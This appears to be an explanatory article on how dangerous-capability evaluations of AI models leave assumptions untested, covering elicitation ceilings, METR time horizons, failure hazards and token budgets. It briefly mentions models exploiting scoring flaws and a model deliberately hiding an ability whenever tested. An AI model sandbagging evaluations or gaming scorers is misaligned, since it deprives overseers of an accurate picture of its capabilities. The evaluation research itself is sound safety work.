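# Unidentifiable assumptions in the uncertainty estimates of dangerous-capability evaluations

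## What a capability evaluation measures and what its data leave open

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence model can do something that would help people cause serious harm. These evaluations usually cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, attacks on computer systems, and AI research that a model carries out on its own. Developers run them before releasing a model, and some outside organisations run their own. Several companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have published safety frameworks in which they name levels of capability in advance, called capability thresholds, and specify the stronger safeguards or halt that would follow if a model reached one. An evaluation typically ends with a report that the model is above or below a threshold.

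An evaluation measures how often a model succeeded under one arrangement of prompts, tools and computing time. The capability threshold concerns what other people could get the model to do with other arrangements and perhaps much more effort. Further attempts under the first arrangement do not measure that difference, and the confidence interval usually reported with a score does not account for it. Even when the interval is narrow, the verdict on whether the model crosses the threshold can therefore depend on an assumption that nobody has tested.

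### From tasks to a verdict

The Frontier Model Forum's industry report *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three common evaluation designs. A relative assessment compares a new model with an older one that its developer has already judged safe. A bottleneck assessment tests a skill that experts believe stands between an attacker and the harm, such as competence in a wet laboratory. In a threat simulation, novices work through a safe imitation of an attack, some with the model and some without it, and the evaluators compare the two groups' results. The result of most of these tests is a success rate on a set of tasks.

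METR is a research organisation that measures how well models work autonomously. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it runs an evaluation. Staff first connect the model to a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and manages the loop of actions and results. They use a small development set of tasks to choose among scaffolds and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run six independent attempts at each task in a separate, larger test set, up to a limit on time and tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). A program scores each attempt, and reviewers afterwards look for attempts in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. One of the harder tasks, which would take a skilled person about eight hours, is to speed up a Python tool that tests trading strategies.

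The work on the development set is a small example of elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, computing power and training that an evaluator uses to bring out what a model can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind METR's method, reports that good elicitation can make a very large difference to performance and that the team did only a limited amount of it. OpenAI's o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet each received about two to three engineer-weeks of work, and the other models ran on the same scaffolding with minor changes at most. The paper therefore calls its results "a reasonable lower bound".

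### The elicitation ceiling

The phrase "a lower bound on what the model can do" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies who is using the model and with what means. If only the evaluator's own set-up is permitted, the best achievable success rate is the rate that set-up produces in the long run. But if the user may retrain the model on worked solutions to the test's own tasks, almost any modern model would score close to 1, including models that pose no danger to anyone. The best achievable rate for the same starting weights can therefore be near 0 or near 1, depending on what the user is allowed to do.

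To apply a capability threshold, evaluators need the elicitation ceiling, which is the best success rate on a set of tasks that a stated class of elicitation effort could reach. One class might be three engineers with a month, a fixed computing budget and ordinary paid access to the model. Another might be a state agency that has stolen the weights and can retrain them. Each class has its own ceiling, so a claim about the ceiling is incomplete unless it names the class.

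Developers do choose a class, though often loosely. The Frontier Model Forum advises them to match their effort to what relevant adversaries could realistically achieve. Those adversaries may be a capable group that can remove safety training or an amateur using a well-known jailbreak. The description of the class should also include a date, because a model that fails with today's tools may pass the same test with tools released later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' published commitments, quotes one framework under which elicitation resources "should be extrapolated out to those available to actors in threat models". The graders gave the framework 75% on this criterion and asked what resources the developer assumed those actors had. They were right to ask, because a developer who promises to match an adversary without describing it has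 not yet stated a class.

Academic work is often even vaguer. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited thousands of papers that test language models and found that only 21.2% of the full texts on reasoning models disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on. In their view, a capability claim without its elicitation conditions is a claim about a testing configuration. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) goes further, describing capability as "elicited, not intrinsic". This seems slightly too strong, since the most a model can do under any fixed class of elicitation effort depends on its weights and differs between models. Even so, the paper sensibly recommends that providers publish a measured capability as a lower bound and disclose the conditions under which they obtained it.

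The elicited fraction is the measured success rate divided by the elicitation ceiling. A fraction of 1 means that no effort in the stated class would have raised the score, and a fraction of 0.5 means that the best effort in the class would have doubled it. An evaluator who reports a score as though it were the ceiling has assumed a fraction of 1, usually without writing it down. How far real evaluations fall short of 1 is an empirical question with its own evidence, but any shortfall means that the score understates the ceiling. Success under weak elicitation therefore demonstrates a capability, while failure does little to rule one out. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, likewise states that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

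### Sixty successes in 200 attempts

Take an invented case with simple numbers. A model makes 200 independent attempts at a set of dangerous tasks and succeeds in 60 of them, so its score is 0.30. The standard error is the square root of 0.30 × 0.70 / 200, or about 0.032, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.36. The developer's framework sets the capability threshold at a ceiling of 0.50, for some class of effort that it has properly described. Write p for the success rate that the evaluator's set-up would show in the long run, c for the ceiling and f for the elicited fraction. By definition,

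c = p / f, or equivalently p = f × c.

The evaluator may have done a fairly good job, with f at 0.75 and a ceiling of 0.40, which is below the threshold. Or the evaluator may have missed half of what was there, with f at 0.50 and a ceiling of 0.60, which is above the threshold. In both cases p, the product of f and the ceiling, is 0.30. Both cases therefore give the same probability to every possible number of successes (about 0.06 for exactly 60 in 200 attempts), so no result of this test can favour one over the other.

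Statisticians and economists describe this situation in terms of identification. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in the economics dictionary entry *identification*, call two sets of parameter values observationally equivalent if they imply the same probability distribution for the data. A function of the parameters is identifiable if any two observationally equivalent sets give it the same value. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, give the usual definition for a whole model, in which the parameter is identifiable if the mapping from parameter values to data distributions is injective, meaning no two values give the same distribution.

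In the example, the parameters are the pair (f, c), and the number of successes in n attempts follows a binomial distribution with success probability f × c. The mapping from pairs to distributions is not injective, because infinitely many pairs have the same product. The long-run success rate is identified because it equals that product. The ceiling c and the elicited fraction f are unidentified because they vary among pairs with the same product. These results hold for any n, so a lack of identification differs from ordinary statistical imprecision, which shrinks as n grows.

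Ordinary imprecision is sampling uncertainty, which comes from a limited number of tasks and attempts and shrinks as they increase. If the evaluator makes 20,000 attempts instead of 200 and the model again succeeds in 30% of them, the interval for the success rate narrows to about 0.294 to 0.306. The ceiling then lies between about 0.39 and 0.41 if f is 0.75, and between about 0.59 and 0.61 if f is 0.50. A hundred times as much data makes each answer ten times as precise but doesn't help anyone choose between them, and they still fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Because the threshold applies to the ceiling and not to the success rate, an evaluator who reports only the interval for the success rate leaves this uncertainty out.

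Econometricians have long drawn this distinction. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) credits the economist Tjalling Koopmans with the idea of supposing that the researcher already has the full distribution of the data, then asking what would still be unknown. Whatever is still unknown is a problem of identification, and larger samples of the same kind cannot remove it. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) points out that a quantity may be identified and still be hard to estimate from the data at hand. A guess about an unidentified quantity may also happen to be close to the truth. For example, an experienced evaluator who puts the elicited fraction at 0.75 may well be right, but the 60 successes are not evidence for that figure.

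Comparing models does not solve this problem. Suppose that an older model, which its developer judged safe, scored 0.35 on the same tasks, and the new one scores 0.30. The lower score is reassuring only if the new model also has the lower ceiling. That requires its elicited fraction to be more than six-sevenths of the older model's (0.30 divided by 0.35), and the two scores do not determine that ratio either. The ratio could quite easily be lower if the new model needs a different style of prompting but was tested with the scaffold that suited the older one.

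### A score as evidence of capability

The example so far rests on the assumption that capability means a success rate on a set of tasks. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, that this is already a theoretical commitment. They argue that a score is evidence of capability only under a theory of what it is to be capable, and that most evaluators leave their theory implicit.

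Four theories from the testing of humans relate capability to test answers in different ways. Classical test theory equates capability with the average rate of correct answers and treats departures from it as random noise. Item response theory assumes an underlying ability and gives each question its own difficulty, so correct answers to hard questions indicate greater ability. Cognitive diagnostic models replace the single ability with a set of skills and specify which ones each question requires. Bayesian network skill models add that some skills depend on others.

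Jo and Wilson then applied all four to the responses of seven open-source language models on eight tasks, drawn from two existing benchmarks that include reworded versions of each question. The first two theories mostly ranked the language models alike but differed on particular results. For example, one Qwen model was equally accurate on a word-category task and a sarcasm task, but its estimated ability was lower on the sarcasm task because the word-category task had harder questions. The results for skills differed more, with the network model giving markedly higher scores for social reasoning than the diagnostic model did. In the diagnostic model, poor answers about film recommendations could be explained only by a lack of social reasoning, whereas the network model allowed a lack of world knowledge to be part of the explanation.

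Jo and Wilson's argument also contains an identification problem like the one above. Suppose a model's success rate on a question is the sum of its true capability on that question and a shift due to the wording. A typical benchmark has one wording per question, so the data determine the sum but not the two parts, much as 60 successes determine only a product. To recover the capability, they assume that the shifts average to zero over all natural wordings, and approximate that average with many rewordings. They concede that no generator of rewordings can match the true distribution of wordings, which nobody knows.

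The demonstration is modest. The models were small, and Jo and Wilson drew the skill map themselves. They also held settings such as reasoning and repeated sampling constant, so they did not test elicitation in the wider sense. Model rankings held up fairly well across the first two theories, which might be enough for someone choosing the better of two models. Rankings are less useful for dangerous capabilities, because a threshold is an absolute level and a change of theory can move a model across it without changing any ranking. Jo and Wilson also note that even using a rough score as an engineering aid commits the user to some view of which variation is noise. They propose that evaluators publish a card stating what a higher score means, how the tasks are structured, which sources of variation they averaged over or held fixed, and whether the result holds under another theory.

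### METR's time horizon

METR's own measure has the merit of an explicit theory. It orders tasks by the time that a skilled human needs for them, and assumes that a model's chance of success falls along a particular curve as that time grows. The formula of Kwa and colleagues is

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)),

where t is the human time for the task and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The human time is the geometric mean over people who completed the task, or an estimate where no such record exists. Each model has two parameters of its own. The first, h, is the 50% time horizon: when t equals h the bracket is zero, and σ(0) is 0.5. The second, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

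The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. For 80%, the expression inside σ must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, so with natural logarithms throughout, the 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/β). A model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86 has an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes. That is a fifth of its 50% horizon, roughly the ratio Kwa and colleagues found. The curve predicts that this model will succeed on about 98% of one-minute tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Because the curve has only two parameters, the horizons for different success rates cannot all vary independently. One of the paper's main authors explains in a later note for METR that better performance on the hardest tasks can lower the 80% horizon, because it flattens the whole curve. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) have since fitted a more flexible curve in *On the estimation and validity of AI time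 horizons*.

To estimate h and β, METR first scores every attempt as a success or a failure, using human performance as the cut-off where the original score is continuous. It then fits the curve by logistic regression. Tasks come in families of similar problems, and METR weights each task in a family of n by 1/√n so that large families do not dominate the fit.

The uncertainty calculation has to use the same grouping, because repeated attempts at one task are far from independent. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, always fails on about a third, and is inconsistent on the rest. In the invented example, suppose the 200 attempts had been five attempts at each of 40 tasks, and the model had solved 12 tasks every time and the others never. The evaluator would in effect have 40 observations, and the interval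 would widen to about 0.16 to 0.44.

METR handles this with a hierarchical bootstrap, which simulates collecting new data by resampling the existing data. In each round, METR draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within each chosen family, then attempts within each chosen task. It refits the curve to the resampled data and records the horizon. The middle 95% of the horizons from 10,000 rounds forms the interval.

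That interval narrows with more data, as it should. In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 moved from 289 minutes (interval 110 to 1,268) to 320 minutes (interval 170 to 729), and the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. The exact figures are now out of date because METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure in March.

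All 10,000 rounds use the same logistic curve, the same cut-offs for success and the same human times, although METR had measured those times for only five of the 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. Every round also reuses attempts that the model made with one scaffold and one amount of preparation. In METR's own comparison of two software platforms, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on one than on the other. Timing people on the other 26 long tasks could replace the estimated times with measured ones. The test as METR runs it has no equivalent step for the elicitation ceiling, because more tasks and more attempts with the same scaffold would narrow the interval only around the horizon that this scaffold produces.

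## Assumptions that better data could test and assumptions that no test result can settle

METR's human times and its choice of scaffold show that assumptions differ in what an evaluator can do about them. Some are conventions, which change the labels on a scale but don't affect any decision. Some make predictions that an evaluator can check against existing data. Others need a feasible experiment that nobody has run. Still others could not be confirmed by a record of successes and failures from any experiment.

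### Conventions

In Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model, the zero and unit of task difficulty are conventions. The model gives each task a difficulty θ and each AI model an ability α, and sets the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) to α − βθ. If an analyst doubles every difficulty and adds 5, then halves β and adds 2.5 times the old β to every ability, every predicted success rate stays the same. No data could distinguish her scale from the original, so the zero and unit are unidentified in the same strict sense as the elicitation ceiling.

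Doubling the difficulty scale and adding 5 does not change the 50% time horizon. The analyst finds the difficulty at which a model succeeds half the time and converts it back into human time, which cancels both changes. Nguyen and Fithian therefore fix the scale by matching difficulty to the logarithm of human time at the shortest and longest tasks. No such cancellation occurs for the elicited fraction f and the ceiling c, because the capability threshold applies to c itself.

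Whether a convention is harmless depends on the claim it is used to support. For example, the claim that one model has twice the ability of another depends on where the ability scale's zero is set, which is an arbitrary choice.

### Assumptions that the present data can test

To fit its curve, METR assumes that the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of human time grows. Nguyen and Fithian checked this assumption with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, which may bend but never reverses direction. All 26 models share the same spline, so it converts human time to difficulty in the same way for each model.

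The fitted spline is close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. In that range, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for the AI models. A rise in the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller step in difficulty than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's plot shows both as the same tenfold increase.

A flexible curve can look good only because it has fitted noise in the data. To guard against this, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results of each group from a curve fitted to the other four. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, combining four scoring rules with three weightings of the tasks. The spline and a fuller version of it, which lets tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, both had better average scores than the straight line on all 12. That straight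 line used a single slope for all the AI models, and it did better on 11 of the 12 scores than METR's standard version, which uses separate slopes.

Much of the improvement comes from GPT-4-era models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, some of whose estimated horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals. For most individual models, there are too few data to show a difference, and for the strongest models the curves nearly coincide. So the straight line was wrong, but the error matters little when judging a recent model. The test also doesn't extend past the longest tasks in the suite, which take people about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian point out that there is no prior reason to expect the relation to stay straight beyond that.

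They also checked whether repeated attempts at a task behave like independent coin tosses with the success probability that the curve predicts. If they did, a model's attempts at one task would all have the same result in about 60% of cases, but the actual figure is 83%. Either tasks of the same length differ a good deal in difficulty, or attempts at one task resemble each other for another reason. The single-run success curve averages over both, so more single runs could not separate the two explanations.

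### Assumptions that a new design could test

For most public benchmarks, only the overall score is available. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) points out that this one number cannot determine both the horizon and the slope of the curve. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks take people 15 minutes, the other half take four hours, and a model scores 70%. A horizon of 3.3 hours with a steep slope (β = 2) gives that score, and so does a horizon of 6.6 hours with a gentle slope (β = 0.5). METR therefore assumes the average slope from its own suite. But the steep curve predicts success on 99% of the short tasks and 41% of the long ones, while the gentle curve predicts 84% and 56%. Publishing separate scores for the short and long tasks would make the assumption unnecessary.

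The harder case is how models fail during long tasks. The hazard is a model's failure rate per minute of human working time, among runs that have not yet failed. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that the hazard is constant. Each model would then have a half-life, so if half its runs survive one hour of work, a quarter survive two. Later fits, including Ord's own, pointed to a hazard that falls as a task goes on. If so, a model that has got through the early hours of a long attack becomes less likely to fail in each further hour. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the success curve cannot support this conclusion.

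To see why, suppose that a model gets through each hour of work with probability 0.9 on half the tasks and 0.1 on the other half, however long it has been working. The hazard is then constant on every task. The model succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks (the average of 0.81 and 0.01). From these two rates alone, the hazard seems to fall, because half the runs fail in the first hour and only 18% of the survivors fail in the second. This happens because the model fails most of the hard tasks in the first hour, so nearly all the surviving runs are on easy tasks. Demographers described this effect in human mortality in the 1970s.

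Zhao's general version sets the chance of success on a task of length t at

p = exp(−Z × (t/s)^k).

Here Z is the difficulty of the task relative to others of its length, s is a constant that sets the time scale, and k is the within-task shape. The hazard falls during a task if k is below 1, stays constant if k equals 1, and rises if k is above 1. An evaluator does not see Z. With one run per task, only the average success rate at each length is visible. METR's curve for that average, rewritten without σ, is

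S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

with METR's horizon h and slope β.

Zhao proves that some distribution of Z produces exactly this curve if and only if k is at least β, so the curve sets a lower limit on k but no upper limit. Differences among tasks can make the average curve flatter than the curve for a single task, but not steeper. With β at 0.8, k could be 0.8, 1 or 2 (a falling, a constant or a rising hazard) and the success rate would be the same at every task length. If β is above 1, the hazard must be rising. Readers can check this from two published numbers, because β is below 1 exactly when the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a ratio of about a fifth, so the hazard could be falling, constant or rising.

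A second run of each task breaks the tie. If the two runs are independent, the chance that both succeed is p squared, or exp(−2Z × (t/s)^k). That equals the chance of a single success on an equally difficult task that is longer by a factor of 2^(1/k). Averaged over tasks, the probability that both runs succeed is

m(t) = S(2^(1/k) × t).

When task length is plotted in doublings, the two-run curve is the single-run curve shifted sideways by 1/k doublings. In the example with easy and hard tasks, k is 1, so the shift should be one doubling. The probability that both runs of a one-hour task succeed is 0.41, which matches the single-run success rate at two hours. If every one-hour task had the same 50% chance of success, that probability would be 0.25.

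When β is 0.8 and tasks are exactly as long as the horizon, one run succeeds half the time whatever k is. Two runs of the same task both succeed 33% of the time if k is 0.8, 36% if it is 1, and 43% if it is 2. This rate approaches 50% as the model gets closer to either always or never solving each task. The invented model that always solved 12 of 40 tasks and never solved the others is an extreme case of this, and its two-run rate would equal its single-run rate of 0.30.

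### What the repeated runs showed

METR already runs each task several times, so Zhao could apply the method to existing data from two public releases, one from before METR enlarged its task suite and one from after. The releases share 155 tasks and some runs, so agreement between them is not a true replication.

No model in either release had a 95% interval for 1/k wholly above 1, which would have indicated a falling hazard. Zhao rightly calls this a failure to detect a falling hazard and not evidence against one. Zhao also separately examined the stronger models, those with a horizon of at least 100 minutes. The older release has five, and all five had intervals wholly below 1, which indicates a rising hazard. GPT-5's estimate was 0.30, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54.

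The results are less stable in the newer release. Nine of its ten strong models had intervals below 1 in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks for which METR had measured human times. Dropping tasks widens intervals, which may explain part of the change. The typical estimate for all eligible models was 0.66 with all tasks, 0.78 with measured times and 0.98 with estimated times, although the last figure covers fewer models. Zhao could not establish the cause.

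Another assumption behind these findings is that the runs are independent. If runs launched together share an infrastructure fault, their results will agree too often, and the hazard will seem to rise when it does not. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis with pairs of runs from different batches. The five older results held. In the newer release, only five strong models had enough such pairs, and three of them still had an interval below 1. This check protects against faults within a batch, but not against something that makes a model's runs alike in every batch.

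The estimates also assume that METR's straight line is right, which Nguyen and Fithian's spline contradicts between 2 and 30 minutes. The conflict is less serious for strong models, whose curves hardly changed under the spline. But when Zhao replaced the straight line with a curve that could take any falling shape, all the intervals included 1 and the data provided little information.

Three other assumptions are beyond the reach of METR's success records:

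- The choice of which tasks to run more than once must not distort the mix of difficulties. If staff rerun hard long tasks more often, the estimate can shift. In two constructed examples with a true 1/k of 1, Zhao obtained 1.14 and 1.73.
- The recorded human times contain errors of unknown size. Depending on how the errors arise, they either inflate 1/k or leave it alone, and the success records do not show which.
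- A two-hour task must behave like the first two hours of a longer one. METR's data never include the same task at two lengths. Without this assumption, a k above 1 might only mean that tasks which take people twice as long are more than twice as hard.

Better experiments could address most of these problems. METR could fix the number of runs in advance and time several people on every task. Zhao proposes cutting a long task into nested shorter versions and running each repeatedly, which would show directly whether the hazard rises. The mathematics of the two-run method takes one line to verify, but the empirical results come from a single author's recent analysis, so it would be premature to base a forecast of long attacks on them.

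### Too little data of the right kind

Econometricians call a quantity weakly identified when it is identified in principle but the data at hand barely constrain it. Long time horizons measured with METR's task suite are an example. When METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, it estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR's results page has since carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

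Suppose a model attempts each of five long tasks once and solves them all. A model with a true success rate of 55% would do as well about one time in twenty, so the result can hardly distinguish a moderately capable model from a nearly perfect one. With 50 tasks, a model would need a true success rate of 94% to solve them all about one time in twenty. More long tasks would thus solve the problem, whereas in the earlier example, a hundred times as many attempts did not help distinguish between the two values of the elicited fraction.

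Weak identification usually produces a wide interval, which serves as a warning. It also makes an estimate depend more on the assumed shape of the curve, because there are few long tasks to correct a wrong shape. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the March correction to the fitting procedure lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier models. The size of that change was a sign that the suite was running out of hard tasks.

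A forum post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, calls the shortage easy to fix and asks for tasks that take between 16 hours and five days. METR's updated results, published in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), include tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If those times were estimated rather than measured, the new tasks reduce the uncertainty caused by the shortage but add uncertainty about how long the tasks take people.

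More tasks also improve the estimate only for the population of tasks METR draws from. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that benchmark tasks are self-contained and easy to verify, while real work often depends on other people and has goals that change along the way. A thousand more self-contained tasks would give a very precise horizon for self-contained tasks, but learning about the other kind of work requires testing it. METR's November update did include some more open-ended tasks.

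### Assumptions that no test result can settle

Suppose the evaluator who saw 60 successes in 200 attempts assumes an elicited fraction of 0.75, which implies a ceiling of 0.30 / 0.75, or 0.40. A second team then spends a month improving the prompts and tools and reaches a success rate of 0.42. Ignoring sampling uncertainty, the ceiling must be at least 0.42, so the elicited fraction of the original test can be at most 0.30 / 0.42, or about 0.71, which refutes the evaluator's assumption of 0.75.

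Suppose that the second team finds no improvement. The ceiling may be 0.30, or it may be 0.60 with a method that neither team thought of. If a third and a fourth team also failed, most people would reasonably become more confident that little was left to find. But that confidence would depend on a belief about how good the teams were at searching, because one would see the same failures with either ceiling.

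Whether testing can determine the ceiling depends on the exact class of elicitation effort. If the class is 12 named scaffolds, each with a fixed prompt and computing budget, an evaluator can run all 12. The ceiling is then the highest of their long-run success rates, and enough attempts will determine it. A class such as "anything that three engineers could do in a month" has no complete list, so no evaluator can test all of it. Developers could make their claims testable by naming a narrow class, but a real attacker need not keep to it.

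A similar difficulty arises if a model deliberately hides an ability whenever somebody tests it, because its answers would match those of a model without the ability. Other kinds of evidence, perhaps from the model's internals, might distinguish the two.

### How to tell which kind an assumption is

An evaluator can classify an assumption by comparing it with a specific alternative. For example, METR says that its human times probably overstate how long an expert would need, because the people it hires come to each task with little context. The assumption is that the recorded times are right for the experts the evaluator has in mind, and the alternative is that those experts would need half as long for every task.

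1. Write down the quantity on which the decision depends and calculate it under both versions. If it stays the same, the assumption is a convention and needs no further attention. Halving all the human times halves the time horizon, so this one is not a convention.

2. Imagine unlimited data of the kind already collected, and ask whether the two versions could produce the same data. Let all the other unknown quantities adjust freely before answering. A rival often seems to fit badly only because the analyst has held something else fixed, as Zhao's rising hazard would if every task had the same difficulty. If no adjustment makes the two versions match, the present data can test the assumption. With human times they do match, since halving every time and the horizon together leaves all predicted success rates unchanged.

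3. Where the versions predict different data, simulate data sets of the actual size under each of them. If the simulated results mostly overlap, the assumption is only weakly testable, and the evaluator should collect more of the observations that separate the two versions, such as attempts at very long tasks.

4. Where the versions match, look for a different measurement that would separate them. It might be a second run of each task, a shorter version of the same task or, for the human times, a group of experts with a stopwatch. The new measurement will bring assumptions of its own, and these need to go through the same steps.

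5. If no obtainable measurement separates the versions, state the assumed value beside the result, give the reason for choosing it, and say which other values would change the verdict.

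## How far above a measured score a model's ceiling may lie

An evaluator who has to state an assumed elicited fraction needs a reason for choosing that value. In the running example, the choice determines whether the estimated ceiling lies below or above the threshold. A score can fall short of the ceiling because the model had too little compute, because the test's rules ended an attempt early or misdirected it, or because the model withheld an ability. Longer runs measure the first kind of shortfall directly, and reading the failed attempts often reveals the second. Withheld ability is harder to detect because a model that withholds an ability may leave the same record as one that lacks it.

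### Budgets that are too small

How far a small token budget understates a model's ability depends heavily on the task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a June 2026 study from the UK AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues gave 12 models far more tokens than published evaluations usually allow. They ran six of the models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI) on five benchmarks under a single set of rules. For two cyber benchmarks, they reused earlier runs, which covered ten models on one and five on the other.

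Each model attempted every task five times with feedback on its answers and five times without. Either way, it could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and when the transcript grew too long, software replaced the older part with a summary so that work could continue. With feedback, the model was told whether each answer was right, and the attempt ended at the first correct one; otherwise it was told only that its answer had been saved. The cyber runs all used feedback.

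| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Models still improving at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | all six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | some, with no clear pattern |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | mostly the newer ones |
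| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | one of six without feedback, two with it |
| HealthBench Hard (medicine) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | none |
| Capture-the-flag (cyber) | 71 | – | 50 million | – | all ten |
| The Last Ones (one long cyberattack in 32 steps) | 1 | – | 100 million | – | three of five |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied between models by almost as much as the average gain. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it.

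These figures put an upper limit on the elicited fraction of a test run at the usual budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average success rate was about 0.42 at the cap of five million tokens, so it must have been about 0.30 at 64,000 tokens. The ceiling with a five-million-token budget is at least 0.42, so the elicited fraction at 64,000 tokens is at most about 0.7. The same calculation gives a limit of about 0.8 for FrontierMath. Both limits would fall if a larger budget raised the score further.

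An attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even when the model could not tell which one. This rule suits some threats better than others, because a person attacking a computer system quickly finds out whether an attempt worked, but a person following a laboratory protocol may not. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks.

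A fixed token budget can also distort comparisons between models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. The newer models solved harder tasks, and more consistently, but did not always need fewer tokens. If a developer tests an old and a new model at the same small budget, the new one may have the lower elicited fraction, in which case the comparison will understate how much more dangerous it is.

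For the last column of the table, McFadyen and colleagues estimated each curve's slope from the last doubling of the budget. They called a curve flat if it rose by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points over the doubling. Each FrontierMath curve rests on 60 attempts, so a single success in that doubling adds 1.7 points, which is enough to make the curve count as rising. Curves can also be flat for different reasons. On The Last Ones, the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, both levelled off, but Sonnet 4.5 seems to have been unable to get far at any budget, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

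### When a plateau identifies a limit

Results from a finite range of token budgets don't show what would happen at larger ones. A success rate that stays flat between five and ten million tokens could start rising again at 50 million if the remaining tasks need longer attempts. To estimate the asymptote, the level that the success rate approaches but never exceeds, an analyst has to assume a shape for the curve.

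In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) used a rule to decide when to believe such an estimate. They measured how well one language model can convey a concept to another, and asked whether stronger models would eventually convey it fully. For each of 1,270 concepts, they had results from 14 models of varying capability.

1. Fit a straight line to the results, and also a logistic curve, y = L × σ(k(z − z₀)). Here z is the model's capability, L is the asymptote, k is the steepness and z₀ is the midpoint, where the curve reaches half of L.
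2. Keep whichever has the better value of a standard criterion (the corrected Akaike information criterion), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.
3. If the straight line wins, call the curve rising and claim no asymptote.
4. If the logistic curve wins, calculate a 95% interval for L. Call the curve bounded only if the upper end of that interval is below the threshold. Otherwise, say that it reaches the threshold.

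The rule labelled 884 concepts as rising, 321 as reaching the threshold and 65 as bounded. Spangher and colleagues then tested GPT-5.6, a much stronger model than any of the 14, and all 65 bounded concepts stayed below the threshold.

The rule applies to dangerous capabilities if z is the logarithm of the token budget and the threshold is the capability threshold, 0.50 in the running example. If the logistic curve fits better and the interval for its asymptote is 0.37 to 0.48, the evaluator may report that this set-up would stay below 0.50 at any budget, provided the logistic shape holds beyond the cap. If the interval is 0.37 to 0.55, the evaluator may not report this, and the rule is to treat the model, as a precaution, as though it reached the threshold. If the straight line fits better, the score at the largest budget is only a lower bound.

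The interval matters because the early part of a logistic curve contains almost no information about its asymptote. Well below the midpoint, the formula is close to

L × e^(−k z₀) × e^(kz),

so the data determine the product L × e^(−k z₀) but hardly constrain L itself. This resembles the way in which 60 successes determine only the product of f and c. Take two models with a k of 2 for each tenfold increase in tokens. One has an asymptote of 0.45 and a midpoint at 10 million tokens, and the other has an asymptote of 0.90 and a midpoint at about 22 million. With one million tokens they succeed 5.4% and 5.7% of the time, and a few hundred attempts could not tell them apart. With 100 million tokens the rates are 40% and 71%. Here a larger budget does settle the question, as long as the logistic shape is right. The criterion in step 2 cannot guarantee that, because it only picks the better of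 the two shapes on offer.

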